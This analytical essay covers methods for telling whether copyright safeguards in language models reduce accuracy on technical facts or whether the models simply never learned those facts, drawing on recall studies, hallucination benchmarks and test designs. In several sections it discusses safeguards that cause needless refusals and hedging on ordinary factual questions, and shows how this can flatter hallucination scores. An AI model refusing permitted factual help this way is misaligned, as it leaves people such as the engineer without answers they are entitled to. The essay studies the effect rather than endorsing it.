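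The choice of material also limits these tests. All but the study of supplied text used requests for passages from famous books, poems and songs, which models are especially likely to have memorized and developers are especially likely to protect. In the study of 200 books, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing from the technical and practical titles. A chatbot's response to a request for the first chapter of *Harry Potter* is therefore a poor guide to how it will answer a factual question about a document that few people have read.

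## How often models fail on rare technical facts anyway

A language model with no copyright safeguard would still get many rare facts wrong. In a 2026 test of facts from little-viewed Wikipedia pages, Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 40% when it answered immediately and about 21% when it could reason first. Most clauses in technical standards are probably less well documented than those facts. If a safeguard raised a failure rate from 40% to 45%, it would account for only one in nine failures, so an engineer who received a wrong moisture limit would have little reason to suspect the safeguard.

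### Missing facts and unreachable facts

Earlier research linked models' accuracy on a fact to how well documented the fact is. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues reported that models such as BLOOM answered a question more accurately if more of their training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. The same year, Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a question set on which models including GPT-3 did worse when the subject had fewer Wikipedia page views. Researchers usually took such results to mean that models had no room to store rare facts.

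*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at Google and the Technion, separates what a model stores from what it can retrieve. The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts with a single, lasting answer that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text. Strict filtering left 2,150 facts, each with ten questions.

The researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the page's text up to just before the answer, 116 words on average. The model either completed the sentence or answered a question that replaced that sentence. It had eight attempts at each task, and the fact counted as encoded if most of the gradable answers to either task were correct. The researchers did not let the model reason before answering, because it might then have worked out a fact it had not stored.

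To test recall, the researchers removed the page's text and asked four questions. Two followed the source's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

For the timber standard, the encoding test would give the model the text up to "shall not exceed" and check whether it continued with "11.5%". If the model did so but gave the engineer a different figure, that would be a recall failure. If it got both wrong, an encoding failure would be the more likely explanation.

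### What 13 models stored and recalled

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models, passed the encoding test on 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33% of them (the paper also gives this range as 26–34%). With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

The recall test is stricter than the encoding test, which widens this gap. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but it fails the recall test if it misses any of four questions. The engineer asks only one question, and it follows the order of the clause. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions followed the source's order and 74% when they were reversed, so 82.9% is the better guide to the engineer's chances with an encoded fact.

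Larger models stored more facts but did not necessarily retrieve them better. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. When the models answered without reasoning, recall failures grew to as much as 40% of facts.

The researchers also compared the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. The last two rows below are calculated from the published results for Gemini 3 Pro.

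| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |
| All facts recalled without reasoning | 84% | 60% |
| All facts recalled with reasoning | 95% | 79% |

Without reasoning, the model's recall was 24 percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the gap would have shrunk by only about three points. Most of the extra failures on rare facts therefore happened because the model couldn't retrieve facts it had encoded.

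Multiple-choice tests can hide this problem. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder, and nine models did better on them. Several of the safeguard experiments relied on MMLU and similar tests, which could miss a loss of recall for the same reason.

None of 104 statistical comparisons found that the phrasing of a question had a significant effect. The researchers wrote one version of each question almost in the source's words and another in more natural language. This is mildly reassuring about copyright safeguards, since the models' recall of a fact did not depend on the question repeating the source's wording.

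The encoding test depended on the source's wording. When the prompt included about a hundred words of the source, the models produced many facts they had not given in answer to ordinary questions. A safeguard against continuing protected text could block these answers, but an engineer would lose little, because anyone who can paste in a standard up to "shall not exceed" can usually read the figure that follows.

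### Reasoning recovers stored facts

The models designed to reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so the researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model locate what it has stored. The models' correct answers also became more consistent across the eight attempts, which suggests that reasoning did not merely produce more varied guesses, some of them lucky.

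Across the leading models, 10–20% of facts were accessible only with reasoning. A company that shortened its chatbot's reasoning to save money could therefore make it noticeably less accurate without changing any copyright safeguard. Anyone comparing two releases would need to know whether the amount of reasoning had also changed.

### From Wikipedia to a little-read standard

These results come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training data, whereas a copyrighted standard may be missing from that data altogether. The researchers describe Wikipedia's facts as relatively prominent and warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere. Page views are also an imperfect measure of rarity, because many websites may repeat a fact from a page that few people visit.

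To estimate roughly how much that could matter, we can assume that a model recalls the technical facts it has encoded as often as Gemini 3 Pro recalled the rare Wikipedia facts it had encoded.

| Share of technical facts encoded | Failures without reasoning | Failures with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5%, as for little-viewed Wikipedia pages | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 68% | 58% |
| 10% | 94% | 92% |

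The lower two encoding rates are invented, and models may recall obscure clauses less well than the calculation assumes. Still, the calculation suggests that reasoning is likely to help much less when documentation is thin, because the model has encoded fewer facts for it to recover. A safeguard that acts on the finished model is also likely to reduce accuracy by less, at most 6–8 percentage points if the model has encoded only 10% of the facts.

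### Professional knowledge in AA-Omniscience

A benchmark of professional knowledge may be a better guide to how models perform on technical questions than one built from Wikipedia. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced such a benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the models answer in their own words without tools such as web search.

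A grading model labels each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is then

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is therefore the share of incorrect answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. If the model gave the engineer "12%", the answer would count as incorrect. A reply saying that limits vary and that the engineer should consult the standard would probably count as not attempted. A second measure, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

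In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Within a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. In October 2026, the firm moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that were too easy for current models and 600 that it had published, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

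Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page shows Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. These scores imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 9%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy. Hallucination rates vary widely among these and other models.

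| Model and setting | Version of the questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 1.1 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 1.1 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 1.1 | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 1 | about 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 1 | 51% |
| MiniCPM5-1B, no reasoning | 1 | 1% |

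If none of these models had learned the timber limit, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would be much more likely to make one up than the two Gemini models, which would nearly always decline or give a partial answer. Hedging from Gemini 4 is therefore weak evidence of a copyright safeguard, because the model may be hedging only because it hadn't learned the answer.

Hallucination rates can also change sharply between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, although it scored seven points higher on AA-Omniscience. Changes this large could easily hide the four-to-six-point difference that the MemFree filter produced in tests with retrieved articles.

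Results also depend on the subject. In the 2025 tests, the leading models in the six domains came from three different companies, so the top model overall was not necessarily the best at engineering or law. Artificial Analysis also publishes a comparison by domain, but it scales the colours separately for each domain, from the worst model to the best. The comparison therefore shows which model is strongest in a domain, but not whether engineering facts are harder than legal ones. The "science, engineering and mathematics" domain also combines widely taught principles with obscure specifications, so a question about a limit in a little-read standard may be much harder than the domain's average question.

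Short-answer tests also tend to miss paraphrase errors. If the expected answer is "11.5%", a grader may well accept a reply that wrongly applies the limit to the average board. The failure rates in both benchmarks therefore mostly reflect fabricated and missing answers.

### How a refusal changes the scores

AA-Omniscience's "not attempted" label covers both refusals over copyright and admissions of ignorance. A safeguard that caused unnecessary refusals could even make the hallucination rate look better. As an example, we can take Claude Fable 5.2's approximate results and assume that a safeguard spoiled five correct answers in every 100.

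| | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual results | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Five correct answers become refusals | 74 | 12 | 14 | 46% | 62 |
| Five correct answers become false | 74 | 17 | 9 | 65% | 57 |

In the second row, the model becomes less useful, but its hallucination rate falls by 11 points. MiniCPM5-1B is the extreme case. It has only about one billion parameters, yet it had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions because almost none of its failures were definite false answers. Accuracy and the net score show the harm in both invented cases, but not its cause.

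Some safeguards act during these tests. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it passed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to the older Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic built this fallback as a safety measure unrelated to copyright. If Opus 4.8 were 10 percentage points less accurate on those questions, the fallback would lower the overall score by 0.9 points. An engineer whose question went to the weaker model might get a worse answer and wrongly blame copyright safeguards.

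Filters that reject a request outright seem to matter little here. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times. It acknowledges in its methodology that blocking may lower a model's score if every available service for that model blocks a question, but calls the effect immaterial. This is some evidence that ordinary factual questions rarely trigger such blocks, though it doesn't cover refusals that the model writes itself or filters that change a few words of an answer.

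### False facts learned during later training

Training a model to reason can also cause wrong answers. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied a common form of this training, in which a model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and receives a reward if the answer is correct. The reward reinforces all of the reasoning, including any false statements in it.

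Suppose a model in training has to name the glue that a timber standard requires. It writes that the moisture limit is 12%, retracts the figure, and then names the right glue. Training makes the whole text more likely, so the model may repeat the false limit when someone asks about moisture.

Atmakuru and Goyal tested six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families. They trained each one on 3,609 questions about long articles and stories, which they had first taught most of the facts in, and separately on 3,609 TriviaQA quiz questions. From reasoning that had led to a correct answer, they extracted false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question that offered the falsehood and three other plausible options. They then calculated

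memorization score = average recall of the falsehood after training on it − recall just before

For comparison, they extracted falsehoods from the models' reasoning about 1,000 questions not used in training. A general change in the models' confidence would affect both groups of falsehoods, but training had rewarded only the first.

Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for the others. It rose in all six models on both sets of questions, by 3.2 to 6.9 points. Retracting a false statement gave almost no protection. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. The models had many falsehoods to learn from, since between 27% and 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained one.

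Choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal do not treat their scores as hallucination rates in ordinary answers. They also measured how likely the models were to generate the false statements themselves. This likelihood rose sharply after the rewarded training step and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for the other falsehoods.

The models memorized falsehoods most strongly on the hardest questions, which they had rarely answered correctly and which probably include questions about obscure technical details. They also became less likely to abstain on subjects they had hallucinated about, by 7.23% on average. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing in general. Here the reward also favours particular wrong answers, so a model might repeat the same false moisture limit with growing confidence.

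Reasoning therefore helps a finished model retrieve facts, but training a model to reason can teach it false ones. Neither effect depends on copyright. But researchers could easily mistake the new falsehoods for damage from copyright safeguards if they compared a model from before this training with a deployed version that also had the safeguards.

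## How to tell a safeguard's effect from a knowledge gap

Researchers can already compare how much a safeguard reduces accuracy on protected documents and on free ones. This test is strongest with an open model, because researchers can search its training data and count the documents that state each fact.

### The model and its training data

OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good candidate because anyone can search its full training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, through infini-gram's *API Endpoint*. The newer model in *Olmo 3* (2025) is stronger, and its 32-billion-parameter base version outperforms Apertus 70B, but infini-gram does not list its training data as searchable.

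The simplest safeguard to test is a decoding filter like MemFree, with only the protected documents on its blocklist. The model's weights are the same with the filter on and off, and the system prompt, amount of reasoning and sampling settings have to stay the same too.

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can count a phrase in trillions of tokens within a fraction of a second. For the moisture limit, a researcher could count how often "11.5%" and "laminated timber" occur within 100 tokens of each other. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks only a sample and may wrongly return zero.

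Exact search also misses figures written in words, such as "eleven and a half per cent". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured a similar problem with names. They labelled Wikipedia so that a search for a football team also finds passages that call it "the team". More than 97% of the passages their search returned were relevant, while with text matching the share fell as low as 27% as they retrieved more passages. However, their labels cover only Wikipedia.

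*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a search that finds reworded phrases in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It rates "gold medal" and "bronze medals" as fairly similar (about 0.62), so it might also match the timber limit to a clause with a different figure. Someone therefore has to read the results and record how many documents state the fact and in how many different wordings. The number of wordings matters because *FictionalQA* found that models learn more usable knowledge from varied text.

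Another tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), can show whether an answer repeats training text by finding the longest stretches that appear word for word in the model's training data. It ends a match at any full stop, and its tokenizer probably treats a decimal point as one, so a match for the timber clause could end at "11." and miss the rest of the figure. It also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source.

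Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match between an answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer. "12%" probably appears in many training documents, so we would expect a match whether the model wrote it because of a knowledge gap or because a filter had blocked "11.5%".

### Matching protected and free documents

Free documents could come from *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It includes patents, US regulations, open textbooks and design documents for the Python programming language, all of which can contain exact limits and definitions. The researcher would still need to check that OLMo-2's training data contains each document.

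Licence labels are not always reliable. Websites sometimes repost protected work under an open licence that its owner never granted, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. They also note that the open licence on a large collection of training text, such as Dolma, does not cover the individual documents in it. A public-domain government report can also quote protected text. Researchers should leave out any clause that appears in both a protected and a free document.

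Each protected fact then needs a free counterpart that matches it in several ways:

- About the same number of training documents state it, in about as many wordings.
- It comes from the same field and calls for the same kind of answer, such as a percentage limit on a material.
- The model answers it correctly about as often with the safeguard off, in a trial run separate from the main test.
- Its wording is about as easy to memorize.

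The last condition is hard to check. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, predicted which passages a model would memorize from how compressible each passage was, how much it surprised the model and how easily the model fitted it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compressibility alone scored 0.60 to 0.78 for one small model, while all the measurements together scored at least 0.90. The researchers took these measurements before the model trained on the passages. OLMo-2 has already trained on the documents, so the measurements would have to come from a model that has not trained on them.

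Document counts matter most because licences affect how widely a text spreads. Anyone may repost a free manual, while a paid standard may exist online as a single file. A filter that mainly affects widely copied text could appear to harm free documents more, simply because they have more copies. *Hubble* suggests that matching the counts removes much of this problem. It inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data, with the number of copies chosen at random. The one-billion-parameter model memorized both kinds about equally, and the eight-billion-parameter model memorized the popular ones only slightly better.

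Researchers could remove the link altogether by choosing at random which documents go on the blocklist, whatever their licence. Apart from the blocking itself, the blocked and unblocked documents would then differ only by chance. Random selection works for a filter, but not for a prompt or a trained refusal, because these depend on what the model treats as protected.

A more expensive option is to plant invented standards in the training data and decide at random how many copies of each to include and whether to put it on the blocklist. When they appear in training would matter, because in *Hubble* the final model had not retained text that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

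### Two kinds of fact and four kinds of answer

Half of the questions should ask for facts that depend on exact wording, such as the maximum moisture content allowed in any board at gluing. The other half should ask for facts that a model can freely reword, such as why boards need to be dry before gluing. If the safeguard affects answers only by blocking exact wording, it should harm answers to the first half much more.

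Graders who don't know whether the safeguard was on would give each answer one of four labels:

- Correct: "No board may be above 11.5% when you glue it."
- Hedged: "Limits vary, so consult the standard." Refusals also belong here.
- Paraphrase error: "The boards should average less than 11.5%."
- Fabrication: "The limit is 12%."

A test of a safeguard's effect has to count refusals and partly correct answers in the total. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* left both out, grading each question by the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six of eight attempts and incorrectly in two, which gives a grade of 75%. If a safeguard turns three of the correct answers into refusals, the grade is still 60%, above the 50% needed to pass, although only three of the eight answers are correct. If all eight answers are refusals,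 the fact drops out of the results entirely. Leaving these answers out hardly mattered in that study because fewer than 5% were partial or unattempted, but it would hide the effect that a safeguard test is meant to measure.

Automatic grading would also need human checks. Two AI graders in the same study agreed on 98.2% of answers, but most of their disagreements involved the partial and unattempted labels. Answers with those labels are the most likely to contain hedging and paraphrase errors.

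### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how much accuracy should fall in each group when the safeguard is switched on.

| Explanation | Protected, exact wording | Protected, rewordable | Free, exact wording | Free, rewordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap only | none | none | none | none |
| The safeguard blocks the wording of listed documents | large | small | near zero | near zero |
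| The safeguard avoids protected works altogether | large | large | near zero | near zero |
| The safeguard reacts to anything that reads like a standard | large | small | large | small |
| The safeguard damages the model in general | similar | similar | similar | similar |

The labels help identify the mechanism. A filter that forces the model to choose another word should mainly increase fabrication, a system that rewrites answers should increase paraphrase errors, and a trained refusal should increase hedging. If the model never learned the facts, the share of each label should stay about the same.

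Researchers can also sort the facts by document count to test the duplication prediction for filters. Testing the long-tail prediction for training restrictions requires a second model trained without the restriction.

### The difference between drops as a formula

Let P₀ and P₁ be the accuracy on protected facts with the safeguard off and on, and F₀ and F₁ the same for free facts. The difference between drops is

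D = (P₀ − P₁) − (F₀ − F₁)

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measures memorization with what economists call a difference-in-differences estimate. It compares how much better a model became at predicting a batch of text after training on it with how its predictions changed over the same period for text it never trained on. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that predictions for both groups of text would have changed equally if the model had trained on neither. For a copyright safeguard, the equivalent assumption is that accuracy would fall by the same amount in both groups being compared if the safeguard treated them alike.

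That assumption can fail when the groups start at different levels of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60% of the free questions and 20% of the protected ones correctly, and a safeguard makes one in ten correct answers wrong, whatever the source. Accuracy falls by 6 points on the free questions and 2 on the protected ones, so D is −4, and the safeguard seems to affect protected facts less. Matching the questions on difficulty in the trial run prevents this.

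Another check is to test a change that doesn't depend on the blocklist, such as the random noise in the CoTaEval tests. D should then be near zero.

Here is an invented result for a decoding filter, as percentages of all answers:

| Facts | Filter | Correct | Hedged | Paraphrase error | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, exact wording | off | 50 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Protected, exact wording | on | 41 | 13 | 9 | 37 |
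| Free, exact wording | off | 51 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| Free, exact wording | on | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Protected, rewordable | off | 58 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Protected, rewordable | on | 55 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| Free, rewordable | off | 59 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| Free, rewordable | on | 57 | 10 | 13 | 20 |

For exact-wording facts, D = (50 − 41) − (51 − 48) = 6 points. For rewordable facts, D = (58 − 55) − (59 − 57) = 1 point. Most of the filter's specific harm is therefore to exact-wording facts. Fabrication rises by 7 points on protected exact-wording facts and by 2 on free ones, and this 5-point difference accounts for 5 of the 6 points.

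With the filter on, the model fails on 59 of every 100 questions about protected exact-wording facts, but it would have failed on 50 without the filter. Of the nine failures the filter adds, three reflect a general loss that also appears on free facts, and six are specific to protected ones.

### How many questions the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of size δ. In simplified form, it is

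n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

If each of the four accuracy figures in D comes from a separate set of questions, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 3,100 questions per cell. At 50% accuracy, one answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so four independent answers, one from each cell, have a combined variance of 1. The required number of questions per cell is then 7.85 × 1 / 0.05² ≈ 3,100.

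Asking the same questions with the safeguard off and on reduces the number greatly, because most outcomes stay the same. If 10% of the questions change from right to wrong or back, the change per question has a variance of about 0.10. The two groups together give 0.20, so n is about 630 questions per group. Other assumptions give these numbers:

| Share of questions that change outcome | Questions per group for a 5-point effect | For a 2-point effect |
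|---|---|---|
| 5% | 310 | 1,960 |
| 10% | 630 | 3,920 |
| 20% | 1,260 | 7,850 |

If 10% of outcomes change, groups of 500 questions, the size used in CoTaEval, would reliably reveal only effects of about 5.6 points or more. Showing that D is 5 points higher for exact-wording facts than for rewordable ones requires about 1,260 questions in each of the four groups, because that comparison combines twice as many figures.

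These numbers are valid only if the questions are independent, and several questions about one standard are not. Miller found that accounting for clusters of related questions tripled the uncertainty on one reading test and multiplied it by 1.88 on a mathematics test that gave each problem in ten languages. A 1.88-fold increase would raise the requirement from 630 to about 2,200 questions per group. Asking only one question per document would avoid the problem.

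The calculation also holds only if nothing but the safeguard changes an answer. Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can have different outcomes in two identical runs. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. A third of them would then change outcome by chance alone, and the test would need about 2,100 questions per group. Averaging ten answers to each question removes nine-tenths of this noise. Miller advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

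Rare facts make the test harder because the model gets fewer of them right, and a safeguard can spoil only answers that would otherwise be correct. If it spoils one correct answer in ten, accuracy falls by 5 points from a baseline of 50%, but by only 1 point from a baseline of 10%. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 3,100 questions per group, even if only 2% of them change outcome. Researchers should choose questions that the model usually got right in the trial run. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, so the main test needs new runs with and without the safeguard.

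Two further checks show whether the test itself works. The first is a null test: running the model twice with the safeguard off should give a D near zero. The second is to make a change with a known effect. For a copyright test, this could be adding a filter that blocks every figure in the protected documents, which should produce a large D. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, and the method it builds on also included changes with a known effect.

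To show that a safeguard is harmless, researchers need to decide in advance how small an effect has to be to count as negligible, and the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, has to lie within that limit. If the true difference is zero and 10% of outcomes change, ruling out an effect of 5 percentage points in either direction takes about 690 questions per group. A study that compares four labels for two kinds of fact also has many chances of a false positive. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for this and calculates sample sizes.

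### When the encoding test triggers the safeguard

The encoding test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* requires a model to continue a source's text, which is the behaviour that a copyright safeguard suppresses. For example, if the prompt ends with "any single board shall not exceed", a filter like MemFree can reject the correct continuation, "11.5%". If the model then writes "12%" in all eight attempts, the fact is classified as never stored, and the researcher would mistake the safeguard's effect for a knowledge gap.

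When the safeguard is a filter, researchers can run the encoding test with the filter off. With an open model, they can also read the probability it assigns to "11.5%" before the filter acts. If that probability is high and the model answers "12%" only with the filter on, the filter caused the error.

Unlearning and paraphrase training change a model's weights, so researchers can't simply turn them off. Testing the model from before the training can show whether it originally stored the fact. To test the later model, researchers can put the same information in a reworded passage, which is less likely to trigger a learned avoidance of the source's wording. If the model completes the reworded passage but not the original, it still stores the fact. If it completes neither, the fact may be gone or only harder to retrieve.

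A model can sometimes pass the encoding test by guessing a typical limit from context. *Hubble* controls for this with a twin model trained on the same data without the planted passages. If the twin also gives the correct figure, the first model's answer is not evidence that it memorized the passage.

Passing also doesn't show that the engineer would get the right answer. In *Hubble*, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could identify personal details from biographies planted 16 times in its training data almost perfectly when the prompt included most of the biography. It was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name, which is closer to an ordinary question.

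### Separating one safeguard from the rest of training

Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot can't isolate the effect of a copyright safeguard, because later training also changes the model's style, reasoning and willingness to guess. The cause is easier to find when developers publish intermediate versions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers released a version from every major stage, including instruction tuning, preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning. If accuracy on protected facts fell only between the versions before and after DPO, researchers could trace the drop to that stage, but not to specific preference pairs among the many used.

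Repeating that stage with and without the pairs that discourage copying would give a much clearer answer. The version without them should receive the same number of ordinary pairs instead, so that both models get equal amounts of training. Running each version several times would show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

Leaving protected documents out of pretraining is a different intervention because it creates the knowledge gap. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* calls the resulting difference in performance the data compliance gap. Measuring it requires a comparison with a model that was trained on the documents.

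### What closed models allow

Outsiders can't count the documents in a closed model's training data, but they can count exact matches for a piece of text on the public web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduced a search tool for this, and its *API Endpoint* covers a recent snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive. A count of zero does not prove that a model never saw a document. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether OpenAI's models recognized text from 34 copyrighted technical books. GPT-4o scored 82% on paywalled passages, compared with 50% for guessing.

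Four tests need only access to the chatbot or its API:

| Test | Result that suggests a safeguard | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add a copyright rule to the system prompt | Accuracy falls more on protected facts than on free ones | Any extra instruction distracts the model |
| Offer the answer in a multiple-choice list | The model picks 11.5% but hedges when it has to write the limit itself | Recognizing an answer is often easier than recalling it |
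| Paste in the source text | The model refuses to state the limit or changes it | The model misread the text |
| Ask for the figure alone, or whether a 12% board is acceptable | The model answers, although it would not explain the clause | A short question is easier |

Each test also needs matched free documents, because the alternative explanations apply to both groups. The first test also needs a control paragraph of the same length on an unrelated subject. The third test can rule out ignorance as the cause of an error, because the prompt contains the limit. But if the model now answers correctly, the original error could have come from a knowledge gap or from a safeguard that reacts only when the model writes from memory.

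Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing. If a model picks the right answer from four options 70% of the time and guesses at random whenever it doesn't recognize the answer, it recognizes about (70 − 25) / 75 = 60% of the answers. Suppose this is true for both protected and free facts, but without seeing the options, the model writes the correct answer for only 45% of the protected facts, against 58% of the free ones. It recognizes but fails to produce 15% of the protected answers and 2% of the free ones. The 13-point difference would suggest a safeguard, or some other feature of protected documents that makes their facts harder to recall.

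The format of a test question can also make the result misleading. The *Hubble* models were trained on some word puzzles in one format and then tested on them in another. They did worse on those puzzles than on ones that were not in their training data.

When researchers cannot turn a safeguard off, they can sometimes use a natural experiment instead. Jia and Nagaraj (2025) used one in *Cloze Encounters* to estimate how much access to pirated books improved four companies' models. They compared the models' scores on 6,349 books in the Books3 collection with their scores on 6,567 others. Popular books might be both more likely to be in Books3 and easier to learn about elsewhere, so the researchers used publication year to predict whether Books3 included a book. This method works only if publication year affects a model's score solely through inclusion in Books3.

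Having a book's text in training raised accuracy by an estimated 21–23% for OpenAI's GPT models and 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model. The effect was larger for less popular books, which fits the long-tail prediction. However, these estimates don't measure the effect of a safeguard. A similar study could do that by comparing engineering handbooks published just before and just after the cutoff for US copyright protection. The handbooks would be almost equally old, but a safeguard that follows the legal date would treat them differently.

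The choice of question also limits what such a study can show. Jia and Nagaraj removed a character's name from a passage and asked the models to restore it. Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this measures exposure to the book's text and very little of what makes a model useful. Asking a model to fill in the missing figure in the timber clause would have the same weakness. The engineer needs to know whether a board at 12% can be glued, so the test should include that question too.
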